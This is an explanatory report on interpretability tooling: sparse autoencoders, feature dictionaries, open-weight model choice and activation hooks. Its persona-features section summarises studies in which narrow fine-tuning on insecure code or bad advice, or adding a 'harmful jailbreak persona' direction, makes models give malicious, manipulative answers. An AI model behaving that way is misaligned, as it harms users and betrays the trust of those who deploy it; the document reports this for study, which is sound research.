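# Open-weight small models and public feature dictionaries as tools for exploring model internals

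## What can be seen inside a language model, and what a feature dictionary is

An open-weight language model is a text-predicting neural network whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Someone who runs it on their own machine can record every intermediate number it computes, and can overwrite those numbers to see what changes. The raw numbers mean very little to a person. A feature dictionary is a tool for splitting them into parts that may be meaningful. It is a learned list of directions, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as being in French. Several groups have published feature dictionaries, and anyone can browse the entries online.

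The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural study, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs.

### One prompt, step by step

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. Each vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every later layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it.

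The five vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two steps. If h stands for the vectors as they enter the layer,

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step uses several attention heads in parallel to move information between positions. At the position of "is", a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector at each position so far, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the value vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights and writes the result into the stream at "is". If one head puts nearly all its weight on "France", it brings information about France to the position where the model has to predict the next word.

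The MLP step (for multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately:

MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

W₁ expands the vector, typically to a much greater length, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W₂ returns the result to the width of the stream. The original transformer used ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the long middle vector is a neuron. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often do the factual lookup, so an MLP is a plausible place for "France" and "capital" to turn into something that points to Paris. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token it knows. " Paris" presumably scores highest, and the process starts again with that token appended.

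The matrices in these equations are the weights. Training fixes them, and they stay the same for every prompt. Everything that the model computes from the prompt is an activation: the stream, the attention patterns, the values of the neurons. Swap "France" for "Peru" and the activations change while the weights do not. And because each component *adds* its output to the stream, the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have written so far. That is why it makes sense to ask how much one head or one MLP contributed. (The equations leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which complicates the sum a little.)

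A user of a closed chat service sees only the text that goes in and comes out, not the weights, residual stream, neurons or attention heads. If the service displays the model's "reasoning", that is also output text, generated one token at a time. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* lists what full access permits: recording every neuron at once, silencing or stimulating any of them, and testing the response to any input. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can do all of this, just as the developer's staff can.

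### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

One way to study a language model is to record which texts make each neuron fire. This sometimes works, but it often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In the standard example, from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the neuron must be strongly active for at least two distinct concepts and changing its activation must affect the model's behaviour on both.

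In the residual stream the plan fails for a more basic reason. An MLP applies σ to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful, but no such operation singles out coordinates in the stream. One could rotate all the stream's vectors, adjust the weights to compensate, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect each coordinate to represent one property, and one has to look for directions instead.

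The superposition hypothesis is the best-known explanation of why a network would mix unrelated things in one neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked it out in detail. A feature, in this literature, is a property that the model represents internally. According to the hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

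*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that stores three colours in two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. To store a mixture, you multiply each arrow by the amount of its colour and add the results. To read a colour back, you take the dot product of the stored vector with that colour's arrow and set the result to zero if it is negative.

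| Amounts stored (red, green, blue) | Resulting vector | Amounts read back |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1/3, 0, 0) | (0.33, 0) | (0.33, 0, 0) |
| (1, 2/3, 2/3) | (0.33, 0) | (0.33, 0, 0) |

The scheme recovers a single colour perfectly. Red alone gives readings of −1/2 for green and blue, and the clipping removes that interference. Two colours come back as the right pair, but at half strength. The scheme fails when all three are present. Full red, green and blue cancel to nothing, and a salmon pink lands on the same point as a dark red. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the vector determines the colour uniquely if at most two of the three are present. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. It also produces polysemantic neurons. If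 the two coordinates are neurons, the first goes up for red and down for both green and blue, and neither neuron responds to only one colour.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce arrangements like this. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A purely linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions, because without clipping to remove some of the error from overlap, that error always outweighs the benefit of storing another feature.

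That demonstration used toy networks, and the paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The hypothesis is still in dispute. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but they can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, that never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though the network has no superposition.

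Rotation is another possible cause of polysemanticity. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can look polysemantic even when features sit on perpendicular directions, with no crowding, if those directions don't line up with the neurons. They say nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. These explanations also treat features as directions, which may not always be right. Barez and colleagues collect evidence that some features are directions and some aren't, and call the idea a useful approximation.

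Whether the superposition hypothesis is true matters less than one might think to someone who just wants to use a dictionary. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods can recover interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so a dictionary could be useful even if the hypothesis is false. This also means that a dictionary full of sensible-looking entries doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. Whether dictionaries improve on neurons is also unsettled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the dictionaries meant to replace them.

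### The sparse autoencoder

The commonest kind of feature dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes one activation vector x from the model, for instance the residual stream at one position in one layer, and tries to rebuild it from a few pieces. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it as two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the n numbers of x into a much longer list f of M numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry of f by a fixed direction, one column of W_dec, and adds the results to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model itself is thought to have. Researchers have to check whether a given latent matches a feature, but many catalogues call every latent a feature.

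In a small example of one pass, n = 2 and M = 3. The three colour arrows from before are both the columns of W_dec and the rows of W_enc. Every entry of b_enc is −0.2, b_dec is zero, and σ is ReLU. The activation to explain is x = (1.2, 0.2).

1. Multiplying by W_enc gives (1.2, −0.43, −0.77).
2. Adding b_enc gives (1.0, −0.63, −0.97).
3. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so f = (1, 0, 0): one latent active, two silent.
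4. The decoder returns x̂ = 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0).

The reconstruction misses x by (0.2, 0.2), which in squared length is 0.08 out of 1.48, or about 5%. Part of this error comes from the negative bias, which silences weak latents but also shrinks the active one. The rest is at a right angle to the active latent, and the dictionary doesn't represent it here. Real dictionaries leave errors too, and the model may be using information in them that an explanation written only in terms of latents would leave out.

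In practice nobody picks the directions by hand. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make this quantity small over a very large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for one fewer active latent. Earlier dictionaries penalised the sum of the latents' activations instead of the count. Training uses no list of concepts. People or language models describe each latent afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. The formula also leaves out the model's final output, so Bricken and colleagues could use a latent's effects on that output to check what its example texts suggested.

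Their main dictionary, trained on 8 billion activation vectors, split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one latent from that work, number 2663, whose top examples are all uses of the word "God". When it is active, the model gives more probability to "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla" as the next token. The neuron that contributes most to this latent, number 407, has an automatically generated description that mentions non-English text with accented Latin characters but not God.

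### Weights, dictionary and catalogue

Making a model "open" to inspection involves three separate objects, and a developer can publish any of them without the others.

With the weights alone, a researcher can run the model on any text, and record and change any activation. They can study neurons and heads directly, or train their own dictionary if they have enough compute. But they start without a list of named parts.

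A dictionary is a file holding the two matrices and two biases of the SAE. McDougall and colleagues released theirs, for Google's Gemma 3 models, as a separate download under a licence that permits reuse. On its own, the file lets a user compare the dictionary's directions with each other, but it contains no activations to decompose and doesn't record which texts activate latent 2663. A user who also has the model's weights can run any text through the model and use the dictionary to decompose the activations at the layer it was trained on.

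A catalogue is a website of entries, each showing a latent or neuron with example texts and usually a short label. Neuronpedia, for example, lists dictionaries for models including Gemma, Qwen, Olmo and Llama. Browsing a catalogue requires no code or special hardware. But a catalogue alone shows only the examples its makers chose to compute, and each label is a guess, usually made by a language model. To try a new sentence or change an activation, the reader needs either the model's weights or a site whose operator runs the model for them.

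Researchers can publish a catalogue of features without releasing the model's weights. The paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first circulated in 2024, describes features from Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic has never released. Outsiders can read about those features but cannot rerun the experiments on them.

The three objects arrived at different times. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights well before it published any description of the model's neurons. For *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score a description of every neuron in GPT-2, and published the results. The fuller text, which AI Singapore reposted in 2024, gives the total as 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, the level at which GPT-4 judged that a description covered most of a neuron's strongest activity, and most of those neurons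 were "not very interesting". The entries in this catalogue were still neurons, with their mixed meanings. Researchers had already tried dictionary learning on language models by then, and Bricken and colleagues mention interim reports on sparse autoencoders that came before their own paper. Two fuller papers followed later in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference the next year, reported latents that automatic scoring rated as more interpretable than the directions from comparable methods, found with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original models. Bricken and colleagues published theirs in October 2023, with browsable online pages for the latents of 90 dictionaries, showing the texts that activated each latent and its effect on the next token.

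## Choosing an open-weight model to study

A model is only worth studying if it shows the behaviour one wants to explain. GPT-2 small is no use for studying how an assistant decides to refuse requests, because OpenAI trained it only to continue text and it has no habit of refusing. Researchers can check for the behaviour before using a dictionary by sampling a few hundred answers and reading them. The choice also depends on whether anyone has trained dictionaries for the model, whether its training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) are public, what the licence allows, and whether the model fits on the available hardware.

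The table compares seven families. The sizes and dictionaries come from Neuronpedia's October 2026 lists, and the last column assumes two bytes per parameter.

| Family | Sizes listed | Public dictionaries | Training data and checkpoints | Licence | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Several sets, one covering the residual stream at every layer | Neither | Modified MIT | 0.25 GB |
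| Pythia | 70 million (the family goes up to 12 billion) | One set, for the 70-million model | Both | Apache 2.0 | 0.14 GB (24 GB for the largest) |
| Gemma 2, 3 and 4 | 270 million to 31 billion | Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, an outside researcher's set for Gemma 4 | Neither | Google's own terms (Gemma 2 and 3) | 0.5 to 62 GB |
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | Several for 8 billion, one for 70 billion | Neither | Meta's own terms | 16 to 140 GB |
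| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 0.8 to 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen-Scope and several outside sets | Neither | Apache 2.0 (Qwen3) | 1.6 to 64 GB |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | One set for each size | Both | Apache 2.0 | 14 to 64 GB |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | One set | Neither | Apache 2.0 | 40 GB |

GPT-2 small is still a good model for learning the methods, because it runs on a laptop and many people have published dictionaries for it. Gemma suits questions about scale, since Gemma 3 alone comes in five sizes. Qwen3 and gpt-oss can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which GPT-2 and Pythia were not trained to do.

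The licence hardly matters to someone who only records activations on their own machine, but it does matter if they want to publish a fine-tuned copy. Apache 2.0 lets them do that freely, while Meta's and Google's terms forbid certain uses and require anyone who shares a modified model to pass on the restrictions. Terms can change between versions of one model family, so it's worth reading the licence for the version being downloaded.

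### When a model learned something, and from what

A researcher can work out what a model computes from its final weights, but not when in training it learned to do so or from which texts. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia models in 2023 to help answer such questions. It trained them all on the same public text in the same order and published 154 checkpoints for each. A researcher who finds a direction for French in the final model can run French text through every checkpoint to see when that direction appears, and whether it appears sooner in larger models.

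Olmo 3 makes the same thing possible in newer and larger models. In November 2026 its developer, the non-profit institute Ai2, observed that language models had changed substantially since Pythia and released five more small models, called Olmicro. They have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and share an architecture and training recipe. Ai2 published the code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training. A researcher can restart training from a checkpoint with different data and see whether a representation still forms, which tests what causes the representation and can't be done with final weights alone.

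In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which web pages had given four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) their latents for villainous or manipulative characters. The models' developers have not published their training text, so the researchers instead used a million web documents from the corpus that Ai2 published with Olmo 3. They ran these through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each latent. The top documents included fan pages about fictional characters, first-person accounts of abuse and opinion posts on political topics. Fine-tuning a model on a latent's top thousand documents made that latent more active in 21 of 23 cases.

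This identifies a kind of text but can't identify the actual sources, because nobody outside the developers knows whether any of those documents was in the training data. Using Olmo 3 itself would remove that doubt, but a document can activate a latent strongly without having helped create it. Testing whether it helped would require adding or removing such documents during training, and Vetter and colleagues did not have the computing budget for that.

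### Memory and storage

At 2 bytes per parameter, 4 billion parameters take 8 GB, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. 27 billion take 54 GB, which needs a data-centre card or several smaller ones. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and fine-tuning needs much more than running. Vetter and colleagues kept this down by loading their models at 4 bits per parameter, which shrinks 27 billion parameters to about 13.5 GB, and by training only small matrices added alongside the original weights. (This technique is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation.)

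Dictionaries also take up space. One with 131,072 latents for a residual stream of width 4,096 has two matrices of 537 million numbers each. At 4 bytes per number, the two matrices take up 4.3 GB for a single layer.

Saved activations are by far the biggest item. The residual stream of Gemma 3 4B is 2,560 numbers wide, so one layer's activations for a billion tokens take

1,000,000,000 × 2,560 × 2 bytes ≈ 5.1 TB,

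and the model has 34 layers. The usual way round this is not to save them: the model produces a batch of activations, the dictionary trains on it, and the program throws the batch away. Someone who only wants to use an existing dictionary has a much easier time. Ten thousand prompts of a hundred tokens each come to a million tokens, or about 5 GB per layer.

### Reaching the activations

Ordinary software for running a language model returns text and discards everything else. To access an activation, a researcher attaches a hook, a function that runs whenever the computation reaches a named point. The hook receives the activation at that point and can save it. It can also replace the activation with a different one, which the model uses in the rest of the computation.

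TransformerLens, a Python library, rebuilds many architectures in one format, so the same point in the model has the same name in each. Catalogues use these names to record where a dictionary belongs. For instance, Neuronpedia lists the hook for one Llama 3.1 dictionary, from Arditi's *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models*, as "blocks.7.hook_resid_post", the residual stream as it leaves block 7. A user who feeds that dictionary activations from another layer will still get a list of active latents, but will have no reason to trust it.

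A different library, nnsight, attaches to a model's original code, so users don't have to wait for someone to rebuild a new architecture. Neuronpedia reported that circuit-tracer, a tool for drawing attribution graphs, worked only with selected models until it added support for nnsight. Users can also run nnsight experiments remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service that keeps large open models loaded on its own hardware. They write the same code as for a local model, and the service returns only the values they asked to save. Someone with a laptop can therefore study models of 70 billion parameters or more, provided that the service hosts the model they want.

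Both libraries are slow compared with the software companies use to serve models to customers. In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the program behind its own website, to close this gap. Lin (2026) explains in *Introducing: interp-engine* that it builds on vLLM, a fast open-source server, and adds reading and writing at 34 standard points, whereas ordinary vLLM gives access only to the residual stream. In Lin's own benchmark on DeepSeek V4 Flash, it produced the same output as the standard Transformers library about seven times faster. His team also checked more than 50 models against other tools and found several cases where the other tools returned incorrect values, which is a concern for anyone who has relied on only one of them.

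With enough engineering, researchers can study even very large models. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified an inference server to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, in one overnight run. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 2 TB, so this is work for a company rather than a student.

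### Persona features, from GPT-4o to 7 billion parameters

Most outsiders will work with models of between 1 and 30 billion parameters, usually hoping to learn about larger models whose internals they can't inspect. Research on emergent misalignment is a good test of whether findings carry over between the two, because it began in a closed model and other people then repeated it in open ones.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) got the same effect from bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.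 The researchers compared the model's latents before and after fine-tuning and found a few "misaligned persona" latents, including a toxic one. Adding or subtracting their directions changed how badly the model behaved.

Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen had started a similar project on open models and stopped when OpenAI's results came out. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, published what they had as a partial replication in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

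1. They trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on the original chat models, using 500 million activations each.
2. They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice.
3. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same medical questions, took the activation at the last token before the answer, and subtracted one average from the other.
4. They ranked the latents by how closely their directions matched this difference, and kept the top 200.
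5. They went through the 200 by hand, with the help of labels from Claude and a test of how far each latent pushed the model towards the bad option in 32 two-way questions. They picked ten latents per model.

The ten latents for Llama included ones for "evil" jailbreak prompts, psychological manipulation and supremacist rhetoric. Qwen's included ones for sarcasm and fictional villains. Removing the ten latents at a single layer substantially reduced the rate of misaligned answers and kept the answers coherent, but some misalignment remained.

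No latent came close to explaining the whole change. The best match on Llama's list had a cosine similarity of 0.134 with the difference vector, where 1 would mean the same direction. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Arditi and Chen say they were surprised that fine-tuning on *good* medical advice also strengthened many of these latents, though by less.

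The published results came from one fine-tuning run per model. When a reader asked about this, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and found that 145 of Llama's top 200 latents and 158 of Qwen's appeared in the lists from all three runs. These included all ten of the selected Llama latents but only five of the ten selected for Qwen.

Vetter and colleagues extended this work to four models and took more measurements. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields. They then chose about 30 latents per model by their labels and added each to the aligned version of the model. Of the 126 latents, 25 produced misaligned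 but coherent answers. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, raised the misalignment rate to 62%, well above the rate from any fine-tuning of that model. The strongest latent in Qwen reached only 16%. Latents drawn at random from the same top-200 lists almost never worked.

So the same kind of finding carried over from GPT-4o to models perhaps a twentieth of its size or less, through quite different methods. OpenAI trained its dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the base model, with 200 times as much text. But nobody outside OpenAI can compare the Llama latent for evil jailbreaks with the toxic latent in GPT-4o to check whether they do the same job. Some of the agreement also comes from how the latents were selected. Vetter and colleagues gave priority to labels about jailbreaks, deception and sarcasm because earlier work had found those, and most of the 200 latents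 that shifted furthest had no apparent connection with alignment. Three of their four effective Llama latents were on Arditi and Chen's list, but both teams used the same dictionary, so the overlap is a check on how they chose latents, not on the dictionary.

A fine-tuning experiment by Vetter and colleagues also suggests that different models have something in common. They had GPT-4o-mini write question-and-answer pairs based on the documents that most strongly activated Gemma 3's jailbreak latent. After fine-tuning on those pairs, up to 10.8% of Gemma 2's answers were misaligned, slightly more than after fine-tuning on pairs based on one of its own latents. Fine-tuning on the original human-written documents, reformatted as answers, mostly made the models incoherent.

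### How small is too small

Vetter and colleagues cite a reproduction of emergent misalignment in models with fewer than a billion parameters, which suggests that almost anyone could study it at home. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report much less encouraging results in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, and a second copy of each on secure code for comparison. They used two random seeds and scored 720 completions from each resulting model. Only the insecure-code versions of Qwen3-235B (235 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts with both seeds. Across all 12 models and GPT-4o, the size of the effect and the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.67, though the largest models account for most of that and GPT-4o's size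 is an outside estimate.

Training data explains a good part of the disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models, including the small ones, became significantly worse, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. But reckless medical advice is much closer to what their test measures. A model that has learned to be careless with patients will do badly on questions about human safety without having generalised very far, so the medical version may be both easier to produce and a weaker phenomenon.

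The training recipe also affects whether misalignment appears. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of bad advice, with ordinary chat making up half of the training data. The misalignment rate was 18% for Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice and negligible for the other five models. Vetter and colleagues, who mixed in no ordinary chat, got 27.5% from the same Gemma model with medical advice, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different datasets. Stopping training early can also hide misalignment. In the insecure-code runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, by the last checkpoint before it appeared.

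All this makes it hard to interpret a failure to find emergent misalignment in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model may be too small, but diluting the training data or stopping training too soon would produce the same result.

### Using a dictionary on a model it wasn't made for

If a researcher fine-tunes a model, or shrinks it to fit on a smaller GPU, the public dictionary no longer describes it exactly. Training a new dictionary takes a lot of compute, so the researcher would rather keep using the old one if it still works.

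A dictionary trained before fine-tuning seems to work reasonably well on the fine-tuned model. The persona studies all used one this way, and the latents they found had real effects. OpenAI's dictionary was trained on the base model and still picked out persona latents in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. That is encouraging for reusing base-model dictionaries on chat models, but it's only one case. The choice of training text is a reason for caution. Arditi and Chen trained four dictionaries for the same layer of the same chat model on different mixtures of text. The one trained only on pre-training text had substantially fewer misalignment-related latents than those whose training text included chats, although they call this an initial result. An old dictionary also has no entry for anything the model first learned during fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues point out that their method could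 only detect existing latents growing stronger or weaker.

Two studies tested pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero to reduce the compute it needs. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B using Wanda, which keeps weights that are large and receive strong inputs. In one middle layer of the pruned Gemma, the dictionary trained on the original model explained 87% of the variance in the residual stream, and a new one trained on the pruned model explained 88%. The gap was wider for MLP outputs, at 63% and 75%.

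Low reconstruction error isn't enough to show that a dictionary's labels still describe its latents after a model is pruned. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) report that when they pruned half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with Wanda, the share of variance that Google's dictionary failed to explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. They conclude that people who prune this way can keep their dictionaries. But the pruning also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 64 to about 34,000, so the dictionary was reconstructing the activations of a model that had more or less stopped working.

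Borobia and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the original and pruned models and counted how many latents had a close match. After Wanda removed 30% of the Gemma weights, 67% of latents had one. But two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their latents. Since a pruned model can't be more similar to the original than the original is to itself, the 67% match is presumably due in large part to a shared random starting point. It is therefore not a reliable measure of how many of the model's features survived pruning.

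Neither study tested quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is the most common way to fit a large model on a small GPU. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned their models in 4-bit form and still got useful results from public dictionaries, which is mildly reassuring, but they didn't measure what was lost. Until someone does, it's safer to repeat important measurements at full precision, even if that means renting a larger machine.

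### When the model can't do it

If a model can't carry out a behaviour, none of its activations correspond to carrying it out, so a feature dictionary can't show how it is done. For example, a model that loses track after three steps can't be used to study how a model keeps or conceals a ten-step plan. Training on insecure code barely changed the alignment scores of Schreiber and Goldstein's smallest models, so those models can't be used to study how such training leads to general malice internally, at least with the same training recipe.

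Vetter and colleagues steered a well-behaved Gemma into giving misaligned answers most of the time by adding one direction. This shows that the model has such a direction and that it can affect the model's answers, but it doesn't explain how ordinary training or an ordinary prompt would produce the same behavior.

Rare behaviours pose a milder version of the same problem. If 240 sampled answers contain no example of a behaviour, its true rate on those questions could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the usual 95% limit. A behaviour at that rate may matter a lot in a product with millions of users, but a researcher would need to sample thousands of answers to collect a few dozen examples for studying the model's internals.

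## Choosing a feature dictionary

A single model may have hundreds of dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues' Gemma Scope 2 paper lists combinations that add up to more than 500 sparse autoencoders for the base version of Gemma 3 4B, and as many again for the chat version. The dictionaries cover different layers and different parts of a layer, and they vary in width (the number of latents) and L0 (the average number of latents active on a token). These settings affect which latents a user will find because of how training works.

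### How training works

The developers run the model on a large amount of text and collect its activations at one point, such as the residual stream after layer 17. They shuffle them so each batch contains activations from many documents, then adjust the dictionary batch by batch to lower the loss. McDougall and colleagues used batches of 4,096. They also divided all the activations from a given point by one constant, because activation sizes can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. They reversed this scaling in the finished dictionaries, so users can input unscaled activations.

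The loss was the same ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀ as in the first section. Its squared error gives far more weight to directions in which the activations are large. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, point out that stretching one direction by a factor of 100 makes an error along it count 10,000 times as much. To test how this affects a dictionary, they used synthetic data with known features. Undoing the stretch raised the match between learned and true directions from 0.51 to 0.91 in one setting, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 in another, where the true features belonged to the stretched space. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss a property that the model stores weakly.

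The encoder produces one number per latent, and the rule σ determines which latents count as active. The table shows three common rules applied to four latents whose numbers are 1.0, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.6.

| Rule | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Every positive number | 1.0, 0.3, 0.05, 0 |
| TopK, with K = 2 | The two largest | 1.0, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds 0.2, 0.4, 0.02 and 0.1 | Numbers above that latent's own threshold | 1.0, 0, 0.05, 0 |

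Early ReLU dictionaries penalize the sum of activations, which shrinks every active latent, even those that should be large. TopK and JumpReLU mostly avoid this problem because they decide which latents are active separately from estimating how active each one is. In this report's earlier SAE example, a bias of −0.2 cut the one active latent from 1.2 to 1.0. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.2 with no bias would have kept the other two latents at zero and the active one at 1.2, halving the squared error from 0.08 to 0.04.

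TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however much or little there is to describe. A variant called BatchTopK sets the budget for a whole batch instead, so some tokens get more latents than others. JumpReLU also lets the number vary, but it is harder to train. A tiny change in a threshold almost never changes how many latents are active, so the gradient that training normally follows is zero nearly everywhere. McDougall and colleagues use an approximate gradient close to each threshold. They also replace the simple count with a penalty for missing a target L*:

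λ (2/L*) (‖f‖₀ − L*)²

This is why their dictionaries come with target L0s such as 10 or 100. A further penalty on latents that fire too often eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

None of this takes the model's output into account. For a few dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues added a short final stage of training that also penalises changes to the model's next-token predictions.

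### Kinds of dictionary

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same vector it reads. Other dictionaries read at one point in the model and reconstruct the vector at another, or cover several layers at once.

| Kind | Reads | Rebuilds | Useful for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | One activation vector | The same vector | What does the model represent here? |
| Transcoder | The residual stream entering an MLP | The MLP's output | What does this MLP compute? |
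| Skip transcoder | The same | The same, with help from a linear shortcut | The same, with the linear part kept separate |
| Crosscoder | The residual stream at several layers | The residual stream at those layers | Which properties persist from layer to layer? |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream entering every MLP | The output of every MLP | How do many layers produce a result together? |

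Suppose an MLP turns "France" and "capital" into a representation of Paris. An SAE trained on the MLP's output might have a latent for Paris, but that latent wouldn't show what in the MLP's input produced it. A transcoder latent has an encoder direction for the input it responds to and a decoder direction for what it adds to the output, so transcoders are the usual choice for attribution graphs.

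Part of what an MLP does may be close to linear, and an ordinary transcoder has to use up latents to imitate that part. A skip transcoder handles it with one extra matrix:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

At a hidden size of 2,560, W_skip adds 6.6 million parameters, which is few compared with the rest of the dictionary. McDougall and colleagues found that W_skip improved reconstruction at a given L0.

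Dictionaries that span several layers address the duplication of latents across layers. A property that enters the residual stream at layer 9 may still be there at layer 22, and separate SAEs for the two layers will each have a latent for it. McDougall and colleagues tried joining single-layer dictionaries into a multi-layer one and got many latents for more or less the same concept. A crosscoder can use one latent for all the layers. In McDougall and colleagues' "weakly causal" crosscoder, each latent reads from a single layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, so it can't use later activations to reconstruct earlier ones.

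Cross-layer transcoders are large because they need decoder weights for pairs of layers. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the parameters. Gemma Scope 2 includes them only for the two smallest models.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 on 19 December 2025. The newer suite covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For every layer, it has SAEs for the attention head outputs, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP, as well as transcoders with and without a skip connection.

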